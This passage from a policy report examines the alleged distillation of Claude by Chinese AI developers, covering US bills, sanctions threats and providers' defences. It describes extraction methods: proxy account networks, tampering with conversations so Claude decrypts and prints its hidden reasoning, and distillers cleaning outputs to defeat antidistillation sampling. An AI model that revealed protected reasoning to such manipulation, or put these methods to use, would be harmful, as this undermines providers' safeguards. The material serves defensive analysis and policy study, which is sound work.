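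The commitment on coordination may be more useful than it looks, because if several providers could compare records, an accusation would depend less on one company's analysis of its own logs, and any later penalty would be easier to defend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed competitors to exchange. US antitrust agencies resolved a similar doubt about cybersecurity in 2014 with a public statement, and Just Security has called for another on distillation.

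### Threats without penalties

The administration became more specific in July. On 22 July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior official had accused Moonshot of covertly using Fable to build Kimi K3. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations, in remarks quoted by Khaleej Times. He set no deadline and limited the threat to distillation that amounts to IP theft. Nobody has tested the legal claim that distillation can amount to IP theft.

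By mid-October, Commerce had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), including DeepSeek, which American officials and companies had been accusing since January 2025. Commerce may have held back because of the trade truce with China, doubts about the evidence or a preference for keeping the threat in reserve. The lack of a listing doesn't clear DeepSeek, since BIS can decline to list a company for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

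Two of the developers that Anthropic accused in September were already on the Entity List for other reasons. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernisation. If Anthropic's account is right, being on the list did not stop either of them from distilling Claude. That isn't very surprising, because they had already lost the access that listing takes away. The threat of listing should work better on Moonshot or Alibaba, which have more access to lose.

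Alibaba stood to lose a large supply of US chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted deliveries of its H200 chips to China. But the approvals show that distillation had not stopped Commerce from licensing very large chip sales to Chinese companies three months after Anthropic's first public accusations, although Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba itself until June.

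### Why the November listings don't count

Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November because it was concerned that they were diverting advanced chips to China, Tom's Hardware reports. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues describe growing pressure on Commerce to explain why it had not acted sooner.

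The alleged offence in such cases is getting hardware to a customer who could not have bought it directly. For example, The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Smuggling chips is separate from distilling Claude, and a company can do either without the other.

The Business Times reported that Commerce also listed Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, though Tom's Hardware describes all six other companies as affiliates of Megaspeed. Even if an Alibaba company was among them, the stated ground was chip diversion, not the distillation that Anthropic alleges. This matters in negotiations to end distillation, because a company that BIS listed over chips can't expect to be removed from the list by promising not to distill Claude.

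No government is publicly known to have penalised distillation itself yet. Providers have closed accounts, and the November rule has burdened several of the accused companies, but that rule applies equally to Chinese developers that have never distilled an American model.

### What the two bills would prohibit

Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. On 5 August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. The two bills define the offence in almost the same words.

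Both bills would protect only closed-source models owned by US persons. A closed-source model is one whose owner keeps the weights private and whose customers use it through an API or similar service under the owner's terms.

**Prohibited conduct.** A "model extraction attack" is the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. It must also involve at least one of the following:

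- getting round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms that specifically prohibit using the model to develop or train another.

This wording seems broad enough to cover using Claude to grade another model's attempts. It also means a customer with an honest account commits an "attack" by breaking the terms. Neither bill sets a minimum size, despite "large-scale" in the Senate bill's name. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project, with 10,750 training examples, could count as an attack if it broke OpenAI's terms.

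**Proof of purpose.** Providers can't see what happens to their models' answers, but officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, a focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. However, a large software company testing a new product might also send millions of similar requests from many accounts shortly before a release.

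The bills cover foreign parties that are based in China or Russia, have a parent company there or act under the control of someone there. They also cover any other foreign party that carries out an extraction attack. They would not apply to an American start-up that did what Moonshot allegedly did, which could be pursued only through the ordinary courts.

**Resellers.** Both bills define a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign party that knowingly supplies accounts to get round a provider's location restrictions. Services that hide users' locations so that they can speak freely online are exempt. The definition doesn't require any distillation, so it would include a reseller in Shenzhen whose customers only want help with their own code. An independent reseller in Vietnam might still fall outside the assessment, which covers only resellers that also meet the definition of a target.

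### From the public list to a penalty

Under either bill, officials would have 180 days to identify who had carried out attacks and who had supplied the accounts. They would report to Congress a month later and update the report annually for three years. They would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of parties that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.

The two bills differ most in what happens next.

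| | H.R. 8283, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the public list | State Department | Commerce Department |
| Time on the public list | Up to five years | Not specified |
| Entity List | An interagency committee votes on whether to add parties identified after the first assessment | BIS must add every distiller identified, and those who helped through fraudulent accounts |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
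| Waiver | None, since the president need not act | Allowed in the national interest, with a report to Congress |
| Exemptions | Humanitarian trade, intelligence and law enforcement, international obligations | Humanitarian trade, intelligence and law enforcement |
| Procedure for removing a name | None | None |

In June Huizenga proposed a revised text in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which moved the assessment and the list to Commerce but kept the sanctions discretionary.

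Senator Bill Hagerty's office, in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), says the bill authorises export controls and sanctions, but the text requires both, using the word "shall". The blocking clause also covers every reseller that the assessment identifies, so a reseller in Shenzhen with no distillers among its customers would face the same asset freeze as Alibaba unless the president waived it.

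The House bill and BLADE also treat past attacks differently. The House bill requires an Entity List vote only on attacks that officials identify after they finish the first assessment. A developer that stopped in time could therefore avoid the vote, though the president could still sanction it and BIS could still list it under existing powers. BLADE requires BIS to list parties for attacks they "have conducted", with no cut-off date, so a developer that has already distilled Claude gains much less by stopping.

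Neither bill specifies how a company gets its name removed. The public list covers attacks "in the past year", which may mean that a name should come off after a year without a new finding, but the House bill also allows publication for up to five years. To have the penalties lifted, a company would presumably use the existing removal procedures at BIS and the Treasury, though it isn't clear that BIS could remove a company that BLADE had required it to add. A waiver could also provide relief, but it depends on what the president considers to be in the national interest, so a company could comply fully and still not get one.

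### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by the beginning of December. H.R. 8283 had only passed committee by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. The Senate referred BLADE to its Banking Committee on the day it was introduced.

The most likely route into law was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating revised language from BLADE, along with several chip bills, for possible inclusion in the act. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions, but that doesn't commit them to penalties for distillation, which negotiators could drop to simplify a deal.

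The Senate failed by 50 votes to 46 in July to begin considering its version of the defence bill, as Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* reports. The version the House passed had no comparable chip controls, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so any such controls would have to be added in the final negotiations.

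Both bills lapse if they have not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to take the text through committee again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which probably matters less for distillation than for most AI policy, since BLADE has two Democratic sponsors and no Democrat on the House committee voted against H.R. 8283. But a new Congress would give critics another chance to change the definitions.

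### Objections and replies

Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 in principle but objects to tying federal sanctions to private terms of service. Terms differ between companies, change often and prohibit much harmless conduct. Under the bill, a provider could expose more people to sanctions by changing its terms. She would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

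Her definition would cover nearly everything Anthropic has alleged, and companies could more easily tell whether they were complying. The main argument against it concerns national security, because a Chinese laboratory with military customers could buy access under its own name from a provider that serves China and break the terms without committing fraud. But Congress could deal with that case separately, without defining every breach of terms as an attack.

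Two House members introduced another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks. The resulting standards would be voluntary, and the bill sets no deadline for developing them.

**Evidence.** Maldonado also expects the public list to depend on what AI companies tell the government, so she wants a published summary of the evidence for each name. Just Security replies that the assessment would improve on the current debate, which has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models are being distilled. Officials would apply one method to every case and examine how much distillation contributed to each laboratory's models. Both points are reasonable, and a published summary would serve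 both. As drafted, the bills require an unclassified report to Congress but no published explanation for each listing, and they bar officials from revealing a provider's confidential information without its permission.

**Research and open models.** Neither bill exempts academic work or security testing, and Maldonado wants Congress to add an exemption. The bills do exclude training that the provider permits, but many academics distil commercial models without worrying much about the terms. A doctoral student in Toronto who broke OpenAI's terms to train a small model would meet the definition of a foreign party carrying out an attack. Officials are unlikely to pursue her under the House bill, but BLADE gives them less discretion because blocking is automatic once they identify someone.

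American businesses could suffer too. Industry groups have complained about the checks that cloud providers would have to carry out, and Just Security considers the complaint legitimate. It recommends wind-down periods and general licences, which are standing permissions for certain dealings with a sanctioned party.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect very few people and entities and to cost the government $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). It expects the cost to American companies to be well below $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant burden on the private sector. That estimate is plausible if the targets are resellers and small laboratories. Blocking the whole Alibaba group, which runs an international cloud and online retail business, could cost American companies much more.

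FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses H.R. 8283, says the bill would close a loophole through which China gets around chip controls. Hansen argues that penalties would give the United States time to develop its models safely. Both arguments depend on penalties reducing distillation, and the cases of Zhipu and SenseTime give some reason to doubt that they would.

Just Security makes a more careful argument against the Senate's approach. A penalty is meant to change a laboratory's behaviour, so the president needs to be able to delay it, attach conditions to it or trade it for verifiable commitments. The House bill preserves that freedom because the president "may" impose penalties. BLADE would require the president to penalise everyone identified and justify each exception to Congress. Its supporters could fairly reply that presidents have had this discretion for years and have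 never used it against a distiller, but a compulsory penalty with no defined way to end it gives the company little reason to change.

**Retaliation.** China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) appeared four days after Bessent's post, and in September the Global Times reported that China had vowed countermeasures against the American claims. The obvious countermeasure would be to restrict rare earth exports again. China suspended those restrictions in return for the pause in the Affiliates Rule, which lasts only until 10 January 2027. If listing is discretionary, the administration can time it around trade talks with China or withhold it in exchange for concessions. BLADE would require Commerce to list the companies within 210 days of the law's enactment, regardless of the talks, unless the president publicly told Congress why he was sparing them.

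## How can providers stop proxy accounts, and at what cost?

Providers can refuse customers, watch for distillation and close accounts without a new law, and they have done all three. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. That figure probably overstates the effect on distillation as a whole. A patient distiller can still spread its work over thousands of accounts that look much like those of ordinary customers, and tighter checks catch some ordinary customers too.

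### Identity and ownership checks

Providers first run know-your-customer checks on who a new customer is, where it operates and who owns it. These stop ineligible applicants who answer honestly or lie clumsily. In February Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The main weakness of these checks is that a false identity can look genuine. Anthropic now says that proxy networks control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, with false identities and stolen means of payment, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

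OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have different rules on ownership. The table draws mainly on a July 2026 comparison by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

| Provider | Access by location | Chinese-owned companies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Permits use in Hong Kong and Singapore | Permits use in Singapore, under policies that ban distillation |
| OpenAI | Restricts access in China and Hong Kong | Permits some, in places where it can enforce its protections |
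| Anthropic | Limits access in China and Hong Kong | Refuses subsidiaries of Chinese companies |

A Singapore company with a Chinese parent could therefore buy from Google, might be able to buy from OpenAI, and could not buy from Anthropic. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

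Anthropic's rule is the strictest, but it may not be the best protection against distillation. When a subsidiary buys access under its own name, the provider can see all its requests in one place and knows whom to suspend. A subsidiary that Anthropic turns away can go to a reseller, which spreads the same requests over many accounts. The strict rule makes more sense as a national security measure, because it also denies Claude to Chinese companies that have no plans to distil it.

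Companies can also rearrange their ownership. The Atlantic Council compares AI access with the spyware trade, in which the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it. The Council recommends requiring every reseller and business customer in the chain to disclose its owners, and tracking company officers and owners as well as company names. This would expose more front companies, but providers would need reliable ownership records from dozens of countries, and someone would have to keep files on individuals who may have done nothing wrong.

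### Payments and links between accounts

Payment checks can flag a card that pays for dozens of apparently unrelated accounts, or a card reported stolen. They provide limited evidence, because a university or company may legitimately pay for hundreds of people with one card, and some resellers use valid cards. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes resellers splitting one subscription among several users.

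Providers therefore look for accounts that behave alike, for example by sending similar prompts at coordinated times. Anthropic's June accusation against Alibaba illustrates why they can't rely on the volume of each account:

28.8 million exchanges / 25,000 accounts = 1,152 exchanges per account

1,152 exchanges / 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer using a coding assistant could easily make 26 requests in a morning. The average of 26 a day assumes that every account stayed open for all 45 days, but Anthropic bans accounts and operators replace them. If each account had lasted only five days, the active ones would have averaged about 230 exchanges a day, which is high but still plausible for a small software company.

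Anthropic's figures for other campaigns give very different rates.

| Alleged activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding customers' requests | About 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Zhipu, collecting reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | Up to 860 |

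A daily limit low enough to affect Moonshot's accounts would make Claude useless for most professional work. Linking accounts is a better approach, because 5,380 accounts that all forward requests meant for another company's model have that unusual behaviour in common, even if each sends few requests. But resellers mix distillation requests with those of other customers, so a provider that closes all the linked accounts also cuts off people who only wanted help with their own code.

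### Classifiers and false alarms

A traffic classifier is a program that examines requests for signs of distillation, such as a narrow range of subjects or attempts to extract reasoning. It can catch a campaign whose accounts all passed the earlier checks. Its main weakness is false alarms, which are numerous even at a low error rate because honest customers vastly outnumber distillers.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

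- fraudulent accounts flagged: 90% × 25,000 = 22,500
- honest accounts flagged: 1% × 9,975,000 = 99,750
- total flagged: 122,250, of which 22,500, or 18%, are fraudulent.

More than four in five of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, the number of flagged accounts would fall to 32,475, and 69% of them would be fraudulent.

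A second check also helps. If the provider put the original 122,250 accounts through another test with the same error rates, about 95% of those that failed both would be fraudulent, but the provider would miss 4,750 fraudulent accounts instead of 2,500. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which they often wouldn't, since a research project that one test wrongly flags as distillation may well be flagged by the other too.

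Anthropic's new classifier has two stages, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic says the system has a false positive rate below 0.1% and is roughly as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons.

According to CNN Chile, the 0.1% refers to requests. A customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a month might therefore have up to ten blocked, so a provider that banned accounts after a single alarm would soon lose many of its best customers.

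### Keeping reasoning traces out of reach

Anthropic's new safeguards focus on Claude's reasoning traces. Other providers also limit what customers see. Some show a summary of the model's reasoning, and Libon and colleagues note that many have stopped returning the probabilities of alternative words, which can teach a student model more than the chosen words alone.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the company's latest restriction. When Claude reasons about a request, the API returns the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's software can't read but sends back with the next message so that Claude has the full context. Distillers had been altering earlier parts of conversations to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ,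 the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the API remove the block instead.

The check applies to every API account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On some models Anthropic also stops accounts from using thinking blocks from accounts they aren't linked to, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue with old transcripts after a ban.

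Honest developers also have to adapt, because many programs shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through, and these edits can now cause errors. Developers can have the affected blocks removed, but Claude may then write significantly more tokens, which raises their bill.

The bigger limitation is that customers still need the final answers. *DistillGuard* found that its student model learned programming just as well from answers without the reasoning steps. Programming is one of the main skills that Chinese developers allegedly extracted.

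### Making answers worse training data

Providers could also alter the answers so that they remain useful to customers but are less useful for training a student. *DistillGuard* tested nine versions of this with the Qwen teacher and student described earlier. The table shows the strongest version of each method. The last column measures the harm to customers as the proportion of the teacher's own mathematics score lost because of the defence.

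| Defence | Student's mathematics score | Student's programming score | Student's conversation score (out of 10) | Teacher's loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Paraphrase the answers | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 8% |
| Replace 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 24% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 13% |
| Remove the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 84% |

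Across the nine versions and three tests, only removing the working had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Deliberately wrong answers harmed the teacher's mathematics more than the student's, so a provider that used them would give its customers worse answers for almost no benefit.

Removing the working cut the teacher's mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%, a drop that looks suspiciously large. If the teacher has already solved the problem, removing its working should not change whether the final answer is correct. The experiment may have damaged many final answers or failed to recognise them, which would also help explain why students trained on them did so badly. A commercial model can reason in a hidden trace and then write a normal answer, so hiding the trace should affect its customers much less.

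*DistillGuard* assumed a distiller who asks each question once and keeps every answer. Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against a distiller who tries harder. This method steers the teacher towards words that a small stand-in model would learn badly from. In its original evaluation, one setting reduced the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%.

This protection largely disappeared when the distiller adapted. On the same school mathematics problems, the distiller recovered much of the student's lost accuracy by cleaning the collected answers. With at least twice as many queries as problems, it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three mildest of five settings. If it could also use an extra feature that some APIs offer, it did so at all five.

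A provider can't tightly limit repeated questions without harming honest customers, who also have to repeat questions because the defence makes the teacher wrong more often. Libon and colleagues estimated how often an honest customer would need to ask again, and found that a distiller who repeated questions no more often than that could still undo most of the protection.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method meant to avoid this drawback for honest customers. Researchers at Peking University, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University designed it specifically to counter distillers who use many accounts.

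A model's answer depends partly on a random seed, a number that determines which of several likely words it picks. Normally each request gets a new seed. In the proposed method, the provider groups questions by meaning, counts each account's questions in each group, and calculates the seed from those two facts:

seed = f(question group, number of questions this account has asked in the group)

A single account never receives the same seed twice, so its answers are as accurate and varied as they would be without the defence. But if 1,000 accounts each ask their first question about sorting a list, they all get the same seed and tend to receive similar answers. The distiller pays for 1,000 answers but gets much less variety than it expected.

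In the simplest version, which ignores the content of the questions, K accounts that each make T requests yield only T different examples instead of K × T. The theoretical limit on the gap between the student's performance on training data and on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 100 accounts, that limit is ten times as large as it would be with independent answers.

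For the main test, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters answered ten phrasings of each problem, and three smaller student models trained on the results. The defence reduced the students' improvement by a useful amount, but they still kept between 56% and 81% of what they gained from ordinary answers. DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on school mathematics problems, for example, rose from 23.7% to 73.2% after training on ordinary answers, and to 60.1% with the defence in place.

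The results also depend on how well the provider groups questions and how closely it links the random choices. In a test on image models with 50 simulated accounts, the student's error score rose from 8.5 to 29.8 with full linking, but only to 9.2 when link strength and grouping accuracy were both 70%. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the method should work less well against broad campaigns and that they can't guarantee protection against a distiller who adapts. They did not test it against such a distiller, so it could still fail as antidistillation sampling did.

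### Blocking, billing and banning

A provider can act against a suspected account without suspending it. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers keep their false positive rates low, which lets some distillers through. It proposes adding random noise to the outputs of flagged accounts. An honest customer flagged by mistake would then get somewhat less accurate outputs but keep the account, so the provider could act on weaker evidence. A distiller can reduce the noise by averaging the outputs of repeated queries, but has to pay for those queries. The method applies to services that return numerical scores, so it is little help when a model returns only text.

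Customers may object strongly to secretly degraded answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it sent requests flagged as distillation to the older Opus 4.8 and notified the user, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building frontier language models without telling users when this happened, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes outrage across the AI community, partly because Anthropic was withholding its latest capabilities from AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". These hidden limits weren't aimed at distillation, but a provider that secretly added noise to an honest customer's results could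 expect a similar reaction.

Anthropic's autumn measures are more open. The company sets stricter usage limits for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests. CNN Chile reports that the charges apply in areas where the false positive rate is below 0.1%. They make it more expensive to search for weaknesses by trial and error, as one laboratory allegedly did with 12,000 requests that each used a different trick. They should be less of a deterrent to someone using a stolen payment card, because someone else pays.

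The final step is **suspension**. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours. A quick ban limits how much an account can collect, but Anthropic says that when it closes one account in a proxy network, another takes its place. Suspension therefore works best when opening a replacement is slow or expensive, which depends on the identity and payment checks.

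### How much have Anthropic's new safeguards achieved?

The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That is a reduction of 90% to 99%, so the headline range appears to measure reasoning tokens rather than all the answers distillers collect. It may be a poor guide to how many ordinary coding answers they still get.

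Even a 90% reduction would leave a lot of data if the campaigns were as large as Anthropic says. For example, removing 90% of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba would leave about 15 million, close to the total it attributed to the three companies it accused in February. Removing 99% would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models.

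Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects. On some days, it says, the amount was too small to measure, which could mean that distillers had given up or that some had found a method it didn't recognise. It admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences, and it expects distillers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely. Experience with antidistillation sampling is a good reason to wait for such an attempt before relying on the 90 to 99% figure.

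Some distillation has probably moved to other companies' models too. Anthropic says that when Zhipu gave up on Fable 5, it turned to another laboratory's model as well as an older Claude. This is consistent with the anonymous reports that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models. Extraction could therefore fall much more from Claude than across the industry.

### Sharing information

A provider that finds a campaign can **report it to the government**, which may be able to combine the report with intelligence and evidence from other providers. According to Just Security, H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary, confidential channel for these reports. Reports can support penalties or diplomacy, but they are too slow to stop a two-week campaign, and officials may have no independent way to check who was behind it.

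Companies could react faster by warning one another directly. The most useful information is fairly narrow, such as the characteristics of a fraudulent account network or a newly discovered extraction technique. So far they have shared little of it because they are unsure whether antitrust law allows it.

According to Just Security, narrow sharing would probably be legal under the "rule of reason", by which courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. But each case needs its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers tend to restrict anything uncertain. Just Security therefore recommends guidance from the antitrust agencies, and also that Congress give companies legal protection for such sharing, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did for sharing information about cyber threats.

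An agreement between AI companies to exchange the technical characteristics of fake accounts looks much like ordinary cybersecurity cooperation. A joint decision by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic not to serve certain rival developers would be much harder to defend, especially if it included companies that had bought access honestly. Any new legal protection should probably cover the exchange of technical information and leave each provider to decide for itself which customers to serve.

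### Cloud platforms and resellers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms. Proxy networks spread their traffic across these platforms and Anthropic's own API, so each company may see only part of a campaign. Anthropic's preserved-thinking rules apply on all three cloud platforms, so distillers can't avoid them by changing platform.

Identity checks are harder to coordinate. A cloud company usually has the customer's billing details, while Anthropic knows more about what distillation of Claude looks like, and detecting a network of proxy accounts may require both. Google also competes with Anthropic by developing Gemini, so the antitrust question is relevant to cloud platforms too when they exchange customer information with Anthropic.

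Just Security says that cloud companies and API intermediaries that do business with listed developers or their affiliates would have to screen their customers under the proposed penalties. Many intermediaries are legitimate, including services that let customers switch between models. Requiring every intermediary to identify its customers would help distinguish legitimate ones from covert resellers, although small services might struggle to afford it.

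Covert resellers can harm their customers as well as the providers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a test by CISPA, a German security research centre, in which proxy access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82% for Google's own API. The reseller was probably substituting a cheaper model. A distiller who buys from such a reseller may train on answers from the wrong model, which unintentionally gives the provider some protection, but an ordinary user could receive bad medical information.

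### Who bears the cost?

**Privacy.** Classifiers have to examine honest customers' requests as well as those of distillers. Identity checks require providers to collect passports, company records and payment details, which criminals could steal and use to open more fraudulent accounts. When companies share information with each other, it could leak from more places. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing technical indicators but not conversations, though other companies would then find it harder to check whether an accusation was right.

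**Researchers.** An academic who tests a model with thousands of similar questions can look a lot like a distiller. Anthropic's extra verification also applies directly to universities, security researchers and start-ups. The method that Diao and colleagues propose would give less varied answers to a university running a large evaluation from many accounts, so they recommend a separate, approved route for such projects. This route would help established universities most, because independent researchers may find it harder to get approval.

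**Customers in third countries.** Ownership rules exclude some companies in places such as Singapore, but companies with no Chinese owners may also face more checks. Most of the accounts that Moonshot allegedly used to forward requests were in Singapore and Japan. If a provider treats traffic from those countries as riskier, it will question more honest customers there. Customers who can't pass the checks may turn to resellers, adding to the unrelated traffic that makes distillation hard to detect.

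**Providers** lose revenue when they block distillers, because distillers often pay for what they use. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A less careful competitor can pick up some of that business, so a provider that strengthens its defences alone gives up income and may not reduce distillation much overall. Anthropic has asked other developers and platforms to commit to stopping distillation too, arguing that distillers already divide their traffic among them.

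## What would a promise to stop have to say?

A useful promise would separately bar using false identities, evading a provider's restrictions on where customers are based and who owns them, and training on answers obtained in either way. It would also name the companies it binds and cover the data they already hold. No accused developer is publicly known to have offered such a promise, and the US and Chinese governments don't appear to have agreed on one.

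### Who could promise what?

| Promiser | What it controls | What it could credibly promise | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its accounts, data purchases and training runs | To use honest accounts and keep improperly obtained answers out of training | That no employee or supplier will ever break the rule |
| Proxy service | Its accounts, customer records and saved exchanges | To identify its business customers and stop selling saved exchanges | Much at all, if its business consists of getting round regional limits |
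| Chinese state | Laws, regulators and police | To publish a clear rule and act on complaints | That every company will obey |

A promise from a developer would matter most, because the developer decides what goes into its models and has a reputation, investors and future releases to protect. But it couldn't honestly promise that its training data contains nothing written by Claude, since people post Claude's answers all over the web. It could promise not to collect those answers covertly, buy them from a reseller or keep any that a supplier delivers.

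Promises from proxy services would be much less useful. A legitimate routing service could agree to verify its business customers and tell the provider who they are. A reseller in Shenzhen that did the same would lose most of its customers, because they use it to avoid those checks. It could also break its promise and reopen under another name within days. It would be more practical for developers to promise not to buy from such resellers and for the state to promise to close them down.

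The Chinese government can regulate both groups. Its 2023 rules on generative AI services already require providers to use training data from lawful sources, so regulators could announce that model answers collected through false accounts don't qualify. Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator what is allowed. Answering would help them and wouldn't require Beijing to accept any American accusation about the past.

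Chinese developers may need their government's cooperation to prove they have stopped. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. If a developer promised to show its training records to the US Commerce Department, Beijing could probably block the disclosure.

### What the governments have said to each other

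In Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters, according to The Straits Times. One US official said the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it constituted IP theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters.

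The Chinese offer means little until the two sides agree on when distillation is IP theft, which even American lawyers find uncertain. China could accept the principle and then decide that no case qualifies. American officials might have made more progress by raising the use of false identities and stolen payment cards, which China can condemn without conceding anything about who owns a model's answers.

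China was less accommodating in public. On 27 July, after Bessent threatened sanctions, the Ministry of Commerce said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models, China Daily reported. The statement also called for more dialogue on AI.

A dialogue did begin in September, but apparently about other things. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site udn. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said chip export controls were not on the agenda. In its view, the governments deliberately kept the distillation accusations out as well. China took part even though US agencies had accused six Chinese companies less than two weeks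 earlier.

At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and whether a stolen model would count. If it did, the United States could in theory use the channel to complain about distillation. But the channel seems better suited to an emergency, such as an AI agent breaking into a power company, than to a three-month collection campaign.

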